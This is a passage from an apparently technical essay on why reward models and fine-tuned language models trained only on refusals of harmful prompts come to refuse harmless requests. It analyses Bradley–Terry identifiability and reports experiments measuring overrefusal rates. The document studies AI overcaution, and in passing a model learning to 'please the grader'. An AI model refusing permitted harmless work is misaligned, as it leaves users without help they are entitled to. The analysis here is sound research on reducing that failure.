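Ford worked out in 1957 when the Bradley–Terry model has finite estimates. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state the condition in terms of sports teams. The estimates are finite if and only if we can't divide the teams into two groups such that one group won every game between them.

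We can check this by drawing an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. Ford's condition holds if we can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. In a refusal-only dataset, every arrow starts at "refuse", so none leads back to it and the condition fails however many comparisons we collect.

Butler and Whelan also show what we can still estimate when the condition fails. The fitted probability that refusing beats complying is 1. The ranking gap reappears in the fitted probability that complying beats a partial answer. Every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well, because no chain of arrows connects the two in either direction.

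The condition holds for all four responses only if the comparisons form at least one loop through them. For example, refusing could beat complying, complying could beat a partial answer, a partial answer could beat a lecture, and a lecture could beat refusing. The consistency tests rule out such loops, so comparisons that pass those tests perfectly can never give finite Bradley–Terry estimates. As with the noisy comparisons discussed earlier, we can learn the size of the gaps only from errors.

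Ford's condition is a problem for ordinary preference data too. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. In contrast, the public ranking site Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models. If every response had a separate score, nearly all reward-model datasets would fail the condition.

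Reward models normally avoid this by computing scores from text features shared across prompts. A short answer may win on one prompt and lose on another, which keeps the weight on length finite. In refusal-only data, however, whether the response is a refusal predicts every result perfectly, which statisticians call *complete separation*. Putting more weight on that feature improves the fit for every pair, so the gap keeps growing even when prompts share features.

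### What stops the growth

In practice something stops the growth, such as a limit on training time or a penalty on large scores. Fang and colleagues describe two standard remedies, a penalty and a prior, which can amount to the same thing. Suppose we add a normal prior on d with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We then maximize n log σ(d) − d²/2, and the best estimate solves

n(1 − σ(d)) = d.

The left side is how strongly the refusals push the gap up, and the right side is how strongly the prior pulls it back toward zero.

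| Number of refusals | Estimated gap | Predicted chance that refusing wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 100 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

If the prior has standard deviation s, the equation becomes ns²(1 − σ(d)) = d. Tripling s therefore has the same effect as collecting nine times as many refusals. The gap depends on the prior and the sample size, not on how bad complying would be.

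For example, suppose a dataset contains 10 refusals to explain how to poison a reservoir and 1,000 refusals to write insulting limericks, and we estimate separately for each kind of request how far complying scores below refusing. The gap is 1.6 points for the poisoning requests and 5.2 points for the limericks. Anyone who read these gaps as a measure of harm would conclude that writing an insulting limerick is far worse than explaining how to poison a reservoir.

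The same thing can happen among the rejected responses. If a dataset pairs refusals with full compliance 1,000 times and with partial answers 10 times, the estimates rank partial answers above compliance. Swapping the two counts reverses the ranking. The demonstrator never expressed a preference between the two, and the person who built the pairs may not have had one.

More sophisticated methods also limit the gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term that pulls predictions toward a prior, and proves that the resulting objective has a finite optimum. The pull gets stronger as a predicted probability approaches 1. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) replaces the fixed labels with ones that move toward the model's own predictions during training, so rarely seen responses keep scores close to the ones they had before training. Both methods prevent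 overconfidence, but they can't recover the true gap from refusals.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* uses labels in which raters report how much better one response is than another, so we can set a target probability below 1. A target of 99% for refusing over complying gives a reward gap of 4.6, and a target of 60% for refusing over a partial answer gives a gap of 0.4. These gaps do carry information about the raters' values, because they come from the raters' reports.

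If every decision was easy, even a perfect record of them reveals little about how bad the decision-maker considers each kind of mistake. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and must trade off two kinds of mistake. It proves that the trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain.

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for wrongly refusing a harmless request and H for wrongly answering a harmful one. A demonstrator who thinks a request has probability p of being harmful should refuse if pH > 1 − p. Refusing a request that is 99% likely to be harmful shows only that H is above 0.01. Refusing one that is 5% likely to be harmful would show that H is above 19, and answering one that is 2% likely to be harmful would show that H is below 49. A dataset of blatantly harmful prompts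 provides only weak lower bounds on H, like the one from the 99% case.

### Scores on different prompts

As the first section explained, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry predictions, and the constant can be different for every prompt. Fang and colleagues explain that fixing one constant determines all the scores only if the comparisons connect all the options. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't connect different prompts, so each prompt keeps its own free constant.

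Suppose a reward model gives 7 points to refusing the house question and 2 points to answering the balloon question. We can't conclude that the refusal is the better outcome, since adding 10 points to all four balloon responses would leave every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine which responses score below 3, so a developer couldn't rely on that cutoff to flag responses.

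Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and analyze the benefits of comparing across prompts. A rater could judge whether refusing the house question is better than refusing the balloon question. That would link the rewards for the two prompts, but to learn whether to refuse the balloon question, we would also need a comparison that includes answering it.

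### Refusing by default

So far we have assumed that a choice reflects reward plus some randomness. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds two other influences:

log odds of a choice = default + attention × reward difference.

The *default* covers habits and the effects of order and format. *Attention* is how strongly the choice responds to the real difference between the options. The reward difference is what the rater would find after considering everything relevant.

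If a rater picks refusing over complying 99% of the time, the log odds of refusing are about 4.6, and each row of the table fits that figure equally well.

| Reward for refusing minus reward for complying | Attention | Default toward refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 46 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | Any | 4.6 |
| −2 | 1 | 6.6 |

In the last row, the rater would judge complying to be better, but a strong habit of refusing hides that judgment. Xing proves that for any reward function and any level of attention, some default reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger network can separate the effects of reward, attention and default.

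The proof covers probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to a demonstrator who always refuses. The conclusion still holds, because for any reward gap, a large enough default makes an unbroken run of refusals as likely as we want.

This plausibly describes many safety datasets, since a worker may follow a rule to refuse everything in a listed category, or may paste in a standard reply. The dataset described earlier, with 20 fixed refusal templates, is the extreme case where the default explains every refusal.

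Xing shows that a reward model often fits such data well, so we can't rely on a poor fit to reveal the default. A reward function can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. A default that adds a fixed amount to one type of response always meets this condition, so the reward model learns it as extra reward for that type. Xing's examples are a preference for familiar formats and one for concise answers, and a stock refusal is usually both familiar and concise. Refusal-only data contain no loops of comparisons, so they meet the condition automatically and can't reveal a default this way.

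With richer comparisons, raters' uneven attention can affect the learned reward. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, in descending order of true reward. Raters favor A over B and A over C by the same small margin in log odds, but favor B over C by five times that margin because that difference is easier to notice. Most raters pick the better option in every pair, yet the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A.

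Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Loops that no reward function could fit accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention would explain the excess, but Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts would too. The loss of accuracy was also tiny, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists than that it matters much for ranking chatbots.

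### Maximum entropy

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends pairing preference training with a separate analysis of the feedback's coverage, because the mathematics that turns comparisons into behavior doesn't fill gaps in the feedback. Where gaps remain, something other than the feedback has to determine which reward function is learned, out of all those under which the demonstrated refusals are best.

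*Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, assumes that the demonstrator balances reward against keeping their choices random, which leads to the choice formula from the first section. The entropy in its name is that of the demonstrator's choices. The method does not similarly favor neutral reward functions, so despite what the name may suggest, it need not stay neutral where data are missing.

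For a single refusal, with a uniform default and β = 1, the loss is

−log [exp(r(x, refuse)) / Σ exp(r(x, y))],

where the sum runs over all four responses. As with pairs, we can always reduce it by raising the score for refusing. If we restrict scores to between 0 and 1, refusing the house question gets 1 and every other response gets 0, so the restriction alone determines the gap. The balloon question doesn't appear in the loss at all, so every set of scores for it fits equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that the original maximum-entropy methods leave such ties to the optimization algorithm.

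Maximum entropy also tends to favor whatever is common in the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* tested this in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the maximum-entropy reward, the truly best routes fell short of the maximum by 0.564 with 1 demonstrator and still by 0.550 with 20. With the paper's own method, which selects a reward from the consistent set, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. In the arithmetic experiment with five tools, the maximum-entropy model preferred the correct response over one with a mistake 32% of the time, compared with 70% for the paper's method.

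Refusals could dominate a mixed dataset in the same way. Suppose a reward model learns a single reward gap between refusing and answering, which it applies to every prompt. If refusing is the preferred response in 1,000 training comparisons and answering is preferred in 10, the best estimate puts refusing ln(1,000/10) ≈ 4.6 points ahead, even if all 10 answers were right for their prompts.

### Penalizing what nobody demonstrated

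*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also proposes a *coverage penalty*, which discourages reward functions that give the highest reward to undemonstrated behavior. The penalty's effect depends on what counts as undemonstrated.

With one response per prompt, the rule gives each prompt x a value v(x) that must be at least r(x, y) for every response y. If nobody demonstrated y on that prompt, v(x) must exceed r(x, y) by a margin δ. On covered prompts, a perfect demonstrator's response must score exactly v(x).

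For the house question, v(x) is therefore the score for refusing, and the other three responses must score at least δ less. This requirement excludes the function that scores everything zero, but it doesn't rank those three responses against each other. The analyst chooses the size of δ.

Nobody demonstrated a response to the balloon question, not even a refusal. The value v(x) isn't tied to any of the four scores, so we can always make it high enough to satisfy the rule. The penalty therefore allows every ordering, including those that put refusing first or last.

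The paper proves that if the demonstrators are perfect, any behavior falls short of the best possible score by at least δ times the share of its choices that the demonstrators didn't make. With δ = 0.5, a system that does something other than refuse on 30% of the covered prompts falls short by at least 0.15. The guarantee holds only for the demonstrators' mix of prompts, so it doesn't apply to the balloon question.

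The result changes if the reward model shares scores across prompts by type of response. On every prompt, refusing then counts as demonstrated, while complying, partly answering and lecturing do not. Suppose the balloon responses start with the scores in the second column, and the penalty subtracts 1 point from each undemonstrated response.

| Response to the balloon question | Starting score | After the penalty, separate prompts | After the penalty, shared response types |
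|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Partial answer | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Lecture | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With separate prompts, all four scores fall equally and complying still ranks first. With shared response types, refusing moves from last to first. A penalty meant to guard against unfamiliar behavior would then cause overrefusal, because refusing is the only familiar behavior.

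### Guarding against the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli object to picking one reward function from the consistent set and acting as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss across all consistent reward functions is smallest. Unlike the other methods, this one also gives how large that loss could be.

An experiment with a simulated driving task used six pieces of feedback to estimate how much a person named Alice preferred one way of driving to another. The reward functions consistent with that feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, and the true value was 0.39. The middle of the range, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas the answer from an arbitrary consistent function could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

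For the balloon question, we compare just two consistent reward functions. Complying is better than refusing by a under the first, while refusing is better by b under the second. The table shows the regret of each response.

| Response | Regret under the first function | Regret under the second function | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | a | 0 | a |
| Comply | 0 | b | b |

If the system must pick one response, it minimizes its worst-case regret by refusing when b is greater than a, as with a = 1 and b = 3. This holds even if the second function seems very unlikely, because the rule uses no probabilities. If the system can vary its response, it should refuse b/(a + b) of the time. In this example that is three quarters, the same share that Manski's rule gave in the previous section.

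Now suppose a = 1 and b = 0.05. The two functions still disagree about which response is best, so the ambiguity fails the all-or-nothing test of Skalse and colleagues. Lazzati and Metelli would instead measure the ambiguity, and find that complying loses at most 0.05 in reward. I think measuring it is more useful, since many disagreements between reward functions are about responses that are almost equally good.

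But we can't learn a or b from refusals. If all we know is that scores lie between 0 and 1, any of the four balloon responses could score 1 while the others score 0. The robust choice is then to pick each response a quarter of the time, which has a worst-case regret of 0.75. If 95% of a chatbot's traffic is uncovered, its average regret could be as high as 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71.

Picking responses at random would be a bad way to run a chatbot, but it shows that worst-case reasoning alone doesn't justify refusing. It does so only if someone has already judged that a wrong answer could do more damage than a wrong refusal. That judgment, which may be sound for questions about explosives, comes from outside the data.

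### Separate or shared scores

All of these methods rank refusing first on the house question. On the balloon question, the result depends more on whether prompts share scores than on which method we use.

| Method | Balloon question, separate scores for each prompt | Balloon question, scores shared by response type |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry without a prior | Whatever the starting scores favored | Refuse |
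| Bradley–Terry with the normal prior | A four-way tie | Refuse |
| Maximum entropy | Whatever the optimization algorithm happens to return | Refuse |
| Coverage penalty | Any ordering | Refuse |
| Robust choice, scores from 0 to 1 | Each response a quarter of the time | Refuse |

In the last column, even the robust method refuses. Sharing scores rules out every reward function that rates answering the balloon question above refusing it, so refusing is never the worse choice under those that remain.

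Real networks fall somewhere between the two columns. They compute scores from features of both the prompt and the response, so training on a refusal of one prompt can raise the score for refusing another by a lot or hardly at all. The size of this effect depends on the network's inductive bias, and we can only measure it by training models and testing them on harmless prompts.

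## Does training on refusals alone make models refuse harmless requests?

No set of refusals can rule out overrefusal, but a model trained only on refusals could still answer harmless requests, such as the question about the balloon. In the experiments below, training only on responses to harmful prompts always made models refuse more harmless requests, though the share they refused after training ranged from under 20% to 100%. These experiments fine-tuned language models rather than reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about learned rewards.

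### Harmless versions of harmful prompts

Xue and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took the harmful prompts from a safety dataset and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o refused the new version, they generated another.

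They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that other developers had already modified to remove most of its refusals. The model refused 3.63% of the harmless rewrites before this training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 71.37% when the training objective gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and answers to ordinary requests a weight of 0.8.

The rewrites are a hard test because they share so much wording with the training prompts. Xue and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o reword them at three levels of looseness. At the loosest level, GPT-4o could drop any detail, so the filing cabinet request became a request about obtaining documents safely from an office. The model trained only on refusals still refused 96.39% of these loosest versions, while the model trained on the mixture refused 45.38%.

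Training Llama 2 produced a similar result with a different format, in which each response began with a few words of agreement before refusing. Refusals of the rewrites rose from 22.18% to 94.73%, and refusals of the loosest versions from 3.21% to 61.85%.

### Other models and other refusals

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started with harmful requests phrased as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. They sampled 64 responses to each request from the model they were about to train, and kept the requests that sometimes drew a harmful response. They then trained the model on its own safe responses to these requests, some of which may not have been refusals. Their test prompts included ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests in the same role-play style.

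In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. They tested it on XSTest, a standard set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on refusal templates. Each of the 30 runs used about 700 harmful prompts from one of five categories, such as crime or hate speech. They tested each model on 500 harmless prompts.

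| Experiment | Harmless test prompts | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Rewrites of the training prompts | 3.6% | 100% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Role-play requests | 20–22% | 74–84% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Ordinary requests | 4.5% | 32–36% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Role-play requests | 14–22% | 90–94% |
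| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | XSTest | 2% | 74% |
| Kasliwal and colleagues, six models | Held-out harmless prompts | 0.4–1.4% | 18.6–99.2% |

Fine-tuning on any data can change a model's behavior, so Gupta and colleagues trained a control model for the same amount of time on ordinary requests and its own responses to them. The 8B control refused 28–32% of the role-play requests and 4.7% of the ordinary ones. Most of the increase in the table therefore came from training on the responses to harmful prompts.

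After López-Ávila and colleagues trained a Qwen model to refuse political requests, its refusals spread to other topics. The number of XSTest prompts it refused rose from 5 to 185.

### How a refusal spreads

Lu and colleagues explain this spread by tracing how training on one example changes a network's response to another prompt. Training on a refusal adjusts the same parameters that the network uses to respond to every other prompt.

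If the only possible responses are refusing and complying, their formula simplifies. After one small update on a refusal of prompt x, the log odds of refusing a different prompt x′ change by approximately

η · (1 − p) · K(x′, x).

Here η is the size of the training step and p is the current probability of refusing x. K is the similarity between the two prompts, measured by how much a parameter change that makes the model more likely to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. If K is positive, training on x makes the model more likely to refuse x′ too, even though x′ isn't in the data.

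For example, suppose a tiny network adds up the weights that apply to a request and refuses if the total is positive. One of its three weights applies to every request, one to requests containing "blow up", and one to requests that would damage property. The question about blowing up a house gets all three weights, the balloon question gets the first two, and a question about how hurricanes form gets only the first.

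For each dataset below, we use the smallest weights that score every training example at least 1 point on the correct side of zero. Standard training tends toward roughly these weights in such a simple model.

| Training data | House total | Balloon total | Hurricane total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the house question | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Refuse the house question, answer the hurricane question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
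| Refuse the house question, answer the balloon question | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

When the network is trained on the refusal alone, all three weights are 1/3 and it refuses everything. Adding the hurricane answer to the training data makes the network answer the hurricane question, but the balloon question stays on the boundary between answering and refusing. This is because the data don't separate the words "blow up" from property damage, so those two weights stay equal. Adding the balloon answer instead puts most of the weight on property damage, and the network then also answers the hurricane question without having been trained on it.

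Lu and colleagues estimated K in a real network for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the first two groups stayed high throughout training. The probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% early in training, even though the dataset contained 20 times as many ordinary instructions as refusals.

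If refusals spread to harmless prompts because the model represents them similarly to harmful ones, reducing that similarity should reduce overrefusal. Lu and colleagues tested this by first training each model to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless ones that sound dangerous, then applying the usual safety training. On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the extra step lowered the refusal rate from 28% to 17% for a 1.5B Qwen model, from 66% to 29% for a 7B Qwen model and from 41% to 15% for Llama 3 8B. All three models also refused fewer XSTest prompts, but the extra step had used prompts from XSTest.

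This is good evidence for the explanation because Lu and colleagues changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. Their estimates of K are less certain because they had to approximate it and considered only the first word or word fragment of each response.

The formula also predicts more spread when the model initially rarely refuses the training prompts, because 1 − p is then larger. Kasliwal and colleagues' results for Google's Gemma 3 4B fit this prediction.

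| Category of training refusals | Harmful prompts refused before training | Harmless prompts refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Crime | 34.8% | 57.0% |
| Sexual content | 8.0% | 68.6% |
| Health advice | 4.6% | 83.4% |
| Legal opinions | 1.0% | 90.8% |

The order is exactly reversed between the two columns, but these are only five results from one model. Another plausible explanation is that K is also larger for requests for health advice and legal opinions, because they resemble ordinary questions more than hateful requests do.

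Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared how individual examples change the parameters of Llama 2 7B. Refusals of harmful prompts changed the parameters in similar directions, so their effects added up, whereas the changes from helpful answers were more scattered. The refusal changes were also closer to those that would teach the model to refuse a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous than to those that would teach it to answer.

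### Does adding the missing answers help?

In the three-weight example, an answer to the balloon question helps more than an answer to the hurricane question. Xue and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding harmless examples to the refusals. One version added about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a widely used public collection, while the other added only 248 examples based on the harmless rewrites. The table shows the Llama 3 model's refusal rates on five sets of harmless prompts.

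| Harmless test set | Before training | Refusals and about 22,000 general examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general conversation) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM-8K (arithmetic problems) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
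| Average of the five | 6.5% | 89.6% | 28.5% |

The matched examples worked far better, even though there were about 90 times fewer of them. They nearly eliminated refusals of arithmetic problems without including any arithmetic, much as the balloon answer fixed the hurricane question in the example. Qwen2.5 7B's average refusal rate was 67.5% with the general examples and 28.5% with the matched ones.

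However, the paper overstates how well the remedy worked. It says the matched examples brought refusals below their level before training, but the average was still more than four times that level on Llama and seven times on Qwen. Its "Avg" column is also misleading, because it adds the average refusal rate on harmless prompts to the average rate of answering harmful ones. The averages in the table above cover only harmless prompts.

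The examples helped only when they were very close to the refusals. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with versions that could drop one detail, the refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, almost as high as with the general examples.

The general examples failed surprisingly badly, given that Lu and colleagues' models, trained on a similar mixture, still answered most harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. One possible reason is that the objective Xue and colleagues used weights refusals separately, which can let a few refusals outweigh many answers. The size of the effect in Xue and colleagues' table may therefore be specific to their setup, but other experiments also show that matched examples help.

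Gupta and colleagues alternated their training examples with an equal number of answered role-play requests. The 8B model then refused 30–51% of harmless role-play requests, down from 74–84%, and the 3B model refused 52–72%, down from 90–94%. Both models still refused more than before training.

López-Ávila and colleagues got the best result by writing a harmless counterpart to each harmful political request. Adding about 5,000 of these counterparts, with answers, to the training data cut refusals of new harmless counterparts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the corresponding harmful requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

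### Missing examples or the training method?

Overrefusal could persist because the data still lack the right examples, or because the training method uses them poorly. Chen and colleagues' experiment lets us compare these explanations. They trained three chat models on 200 refusals, 200 answers to ordinary requests and 100 answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then repeated the training with the same data but a different update rule. For each of those 100 answers, the new rule removed the part of the parameter change along the main directions shared by refusals.

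The table shows the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that the models failed to answer.

| Model | Before this training | Standard training with the added answers | Same data, different update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 34% | 28% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 41% | 30% |
| Gemma 7B | 38% | 42% | 34% |

For the two Llama models, standard training on the examples lowered the failure rate by about 40 points, and the new update rule lowered it by another 6 to 11, so missing examples seem to be the larger problem for these models. For Gemma, standard training made the rate slightly worse, and only the new rule improved it. All three models had already had safety training, so this experiment measures how easily overrefusal can be removed rather than how it first arises.

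Xue and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model generated its own responses, a fixed rule scored them for harmfulness, and a penalty limited how far the model drifted from its starting point. With the same Llama 3 model and the same general examples, refusals of arithmetic problems fell from 95.75% to 0%, and refusals of general conversation prompts fell from 57.22% to 6.67%. But the model still refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

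This pattern suggests that the training method largely determines whether refusal spreads to distant prompts, while nearby prompts need matched examples. With the matched examples, the reinforcement-learning model refused 57.09% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. However, the algorithm wasn't the only difference in this comparison, because the fixed rule could also score responses other than refusals.

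The amount of training also affects whether a model refuses harmless requests. Widening the gap between refusing and complying always lowers the loss on refusals, so training keeps widening it even after the model refuses nearly every harmful prompt. Kasliwal and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, then added the difference between the two copies' parameters to the original model at several strengths.

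| Category and strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, 1.0 | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| Crime, 1.5 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| Crime, 2.0 | 99.2% | 42.0% |
| Health, 1.0 | 47.2% | 4.2% |
| Health, 1.5 | 89.0% | 40.2% |
| Health, 2.0 | 99.0% | 89.2% |

For crime, raising the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 96.0% to 99.2% increased overrefusal by 34 percentage points. Stopping training earlier would avoid most of this increase. Health advice had no comparable stopping point, because overrefusal was already 40.2% when the model refused 89.0% of harmful prompts.

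Kasliwal and colleagues' main method changes only the small part of the network most involved in refusing, and keeps refusals of harmless prompts between 0.6% and 15.8%. They used harmless prompts to choose the strength of the change, so this doesn't show that training on refusals alone is enough to keep the rate that low.

### The wording of the refusals

Kim and Kim trained several base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 responses to harmful prompts. They kept the harmful prompts the same and varied only the wording of the responses. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B properly answered depended heavily on that wording.

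| Training response to harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% |

In every version, the model complied with only 2–6% of harmful prompts. Adding "Thank you for asking!" lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by 27 percentage points, even though the phrase contains no information about what to refuse. Kim and Kim attribute the drop to the repeated opening, which makes the network more likely to associate a fixed response with superficial features of the prompt.

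In one experiment, researchers added the stock refusal only to training responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88–90% when the stock refusal accompanied a different word. The result for "money" was less clear, because the model answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever word the researchers chose.

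In the running example, "reasons only" is closer to lecturing than to refusing. A dataset of lectures could therefore cause less overrefusal than a dataset of short refusals, though both train the model not to comply. Kim and Kim's mixture also contained ordinary instructions, so we can't tell from their results how large the difference would be without any answered requests.

The source of the answers can also matter. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers from an outside dataset, and the trained Qwen model refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts. When they replaced those answers with the model's own, it refused 5.2%. They also checked the new answers and discarded any that refused, so the improvement may have come partly from cleaner data.

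These results make it unlikely that overrefusal simply reflects a network's inability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that harmless prompts that sound dangerous lie between safe and harmful prompts in the internal activity of Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues found a separation between harmful prompts and those that only sound dangerous in the middle of the same network, but it faded in later layers. The network may therefore represent the difference without using it to choose a response. Lu and colleagues are more doubtful, and report that classifiers using the internal activity of recent models still distinguish the two kinds of prompt poorly.

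### Model size and measurement

Larger models don't consistently overrefuse less. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the 3B model overrefused more than the 8B model after training. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the 7B Qwen model refused 66% of OR-Bench prompts and the 1.5B model refused 28%, but the smaller model was also much worse at refusing harmful prompts. Kim and Kim found that the wording of refusals also mattered at other model sizes, but they tested no model above 80 billion parameters, which leaves the largest current models untested.

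Safety training can also make models that reason at length before responding refuse harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests several safety-training methods for such models on 500 ordinary Alpaca requests. It reports that a model trained with one method reliably refused harmful requests but often refused ordinary ones too, and that the paper's own method still caused some overrefusal.

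Released chat models, which developers train on much more than refusals, usually start with lower refusal rates on harmless requests. Qwen3-8B refused 2% of XSTest before López-Ávila and colleagues trained it further, and Llama 3 8B refused 4.5% of ordinary requests in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Older models did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests, where Llama 2 7B failed to answer 20% of harmless XSTest prompts and Gemma 7B 30%.

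The method of counting refusals affects these figures. Xue and colleagues searched responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and Lu and colleagues used a similar filter. Such filters can overcount or undercount refusals, as two responses from Kim and Kim's models show. One model, trained on stock refusals, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, then began to recommend a way to learn. A keyword search would count this as a refusal, although it may be a partial answer. Another model, trained only on reasons, answered the house question by explaining that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous. The same search could count this as compliance, although the response gave no instructions.

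Kim and Kim instead used a language model as a judge and counted partial refusals as failures to answer. On harmless prompts, the judge agreed closely with human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement). Gupta, López-Ávila, Kasliwal and their colleagues used trained classifiers or language-model judges and also found large increases in overrefusal. So keyword counting can't explain the overall result, but we shouldn't compare exact percentages across studies.

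### What this implies for reward models

There is much less evidence about reward models. The closest example is Bianchi and colleagues' reward model, described in the first section, which often mistook helpfulness for harmfulness. But it was a single model, and its training data contained harmful answers as well as refusals.

Benchmarks could test this more directly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives scoring instructions for two parts of a reward-model benchmark based on XSTest. The better response is the clearer and safer refusal when a model should refuse the prompt, and the direct and accurate answer when it should comply. A reward model that always scored refusals above answers could do well on the harmful prompts while failing on the harmless ones, so we would need to see the two scores separately. To learn how refusal-only data affect a reward model, someone would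 have to train one on comparisons that use only harmful prompts and always prefer the refusal, and then run this test.

Developers' methods offer weaker evidence. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions to responses and adds a separate check for whether each refusal was justified. The check is useful because users may complain even about justified refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores for each response to a harmless prompt, one from a general reward model and one from GPT-5-mini, which rates how severely the response refuses. On GPT-5-mini's five-point scale, a partial refusal with a useful alternative counts as milder than a flat refusal. The addition of a second score suggests that the general reward model didn't discourage refusals enough, but we can't tell from this design how often it scored them too highly.

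We can also infer a reward from a fine-tuned model's behavior, using the first section's formula. In that formula, β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. Suppose training raises the probability of refusing the balloon question from 1% to 50%, and the model otherwise complies. The log odds of refusing rise from −4.6 to 0, so the implied reward is 4.6β higher for refusing than for complying.

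This calculation gives conflicting results for Xue and colleagues' two Llama 3 models. The supervised model refused almost every arithmetic problem, which implies a large reward for refusing them. The reinforcement-learning model started from the same network, used the same general examples and refused none, which implies no such reward. So we can't infer from a fine-tuned model's refusals which reward function a reward model would learn from the same demonstrations.

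## Which value does a model adopt when its demonstrations fit several?

A model that answers the question about blowing up a balloon hasn't overrefused, but it may still have learned the wrong value. Of the six invented rules behind the same refusals, three would lead a model to answer that question: "avoid harm", "please the grader" and "avoid blame". We therefore can't determine from refusal rates which of the three a model follows. To find out, we need demonstrations that fit several values and test prompts on which those values lead to different responses. The most direct experiment of this kind used preferences about cheese.

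### Two values from the same cheeses

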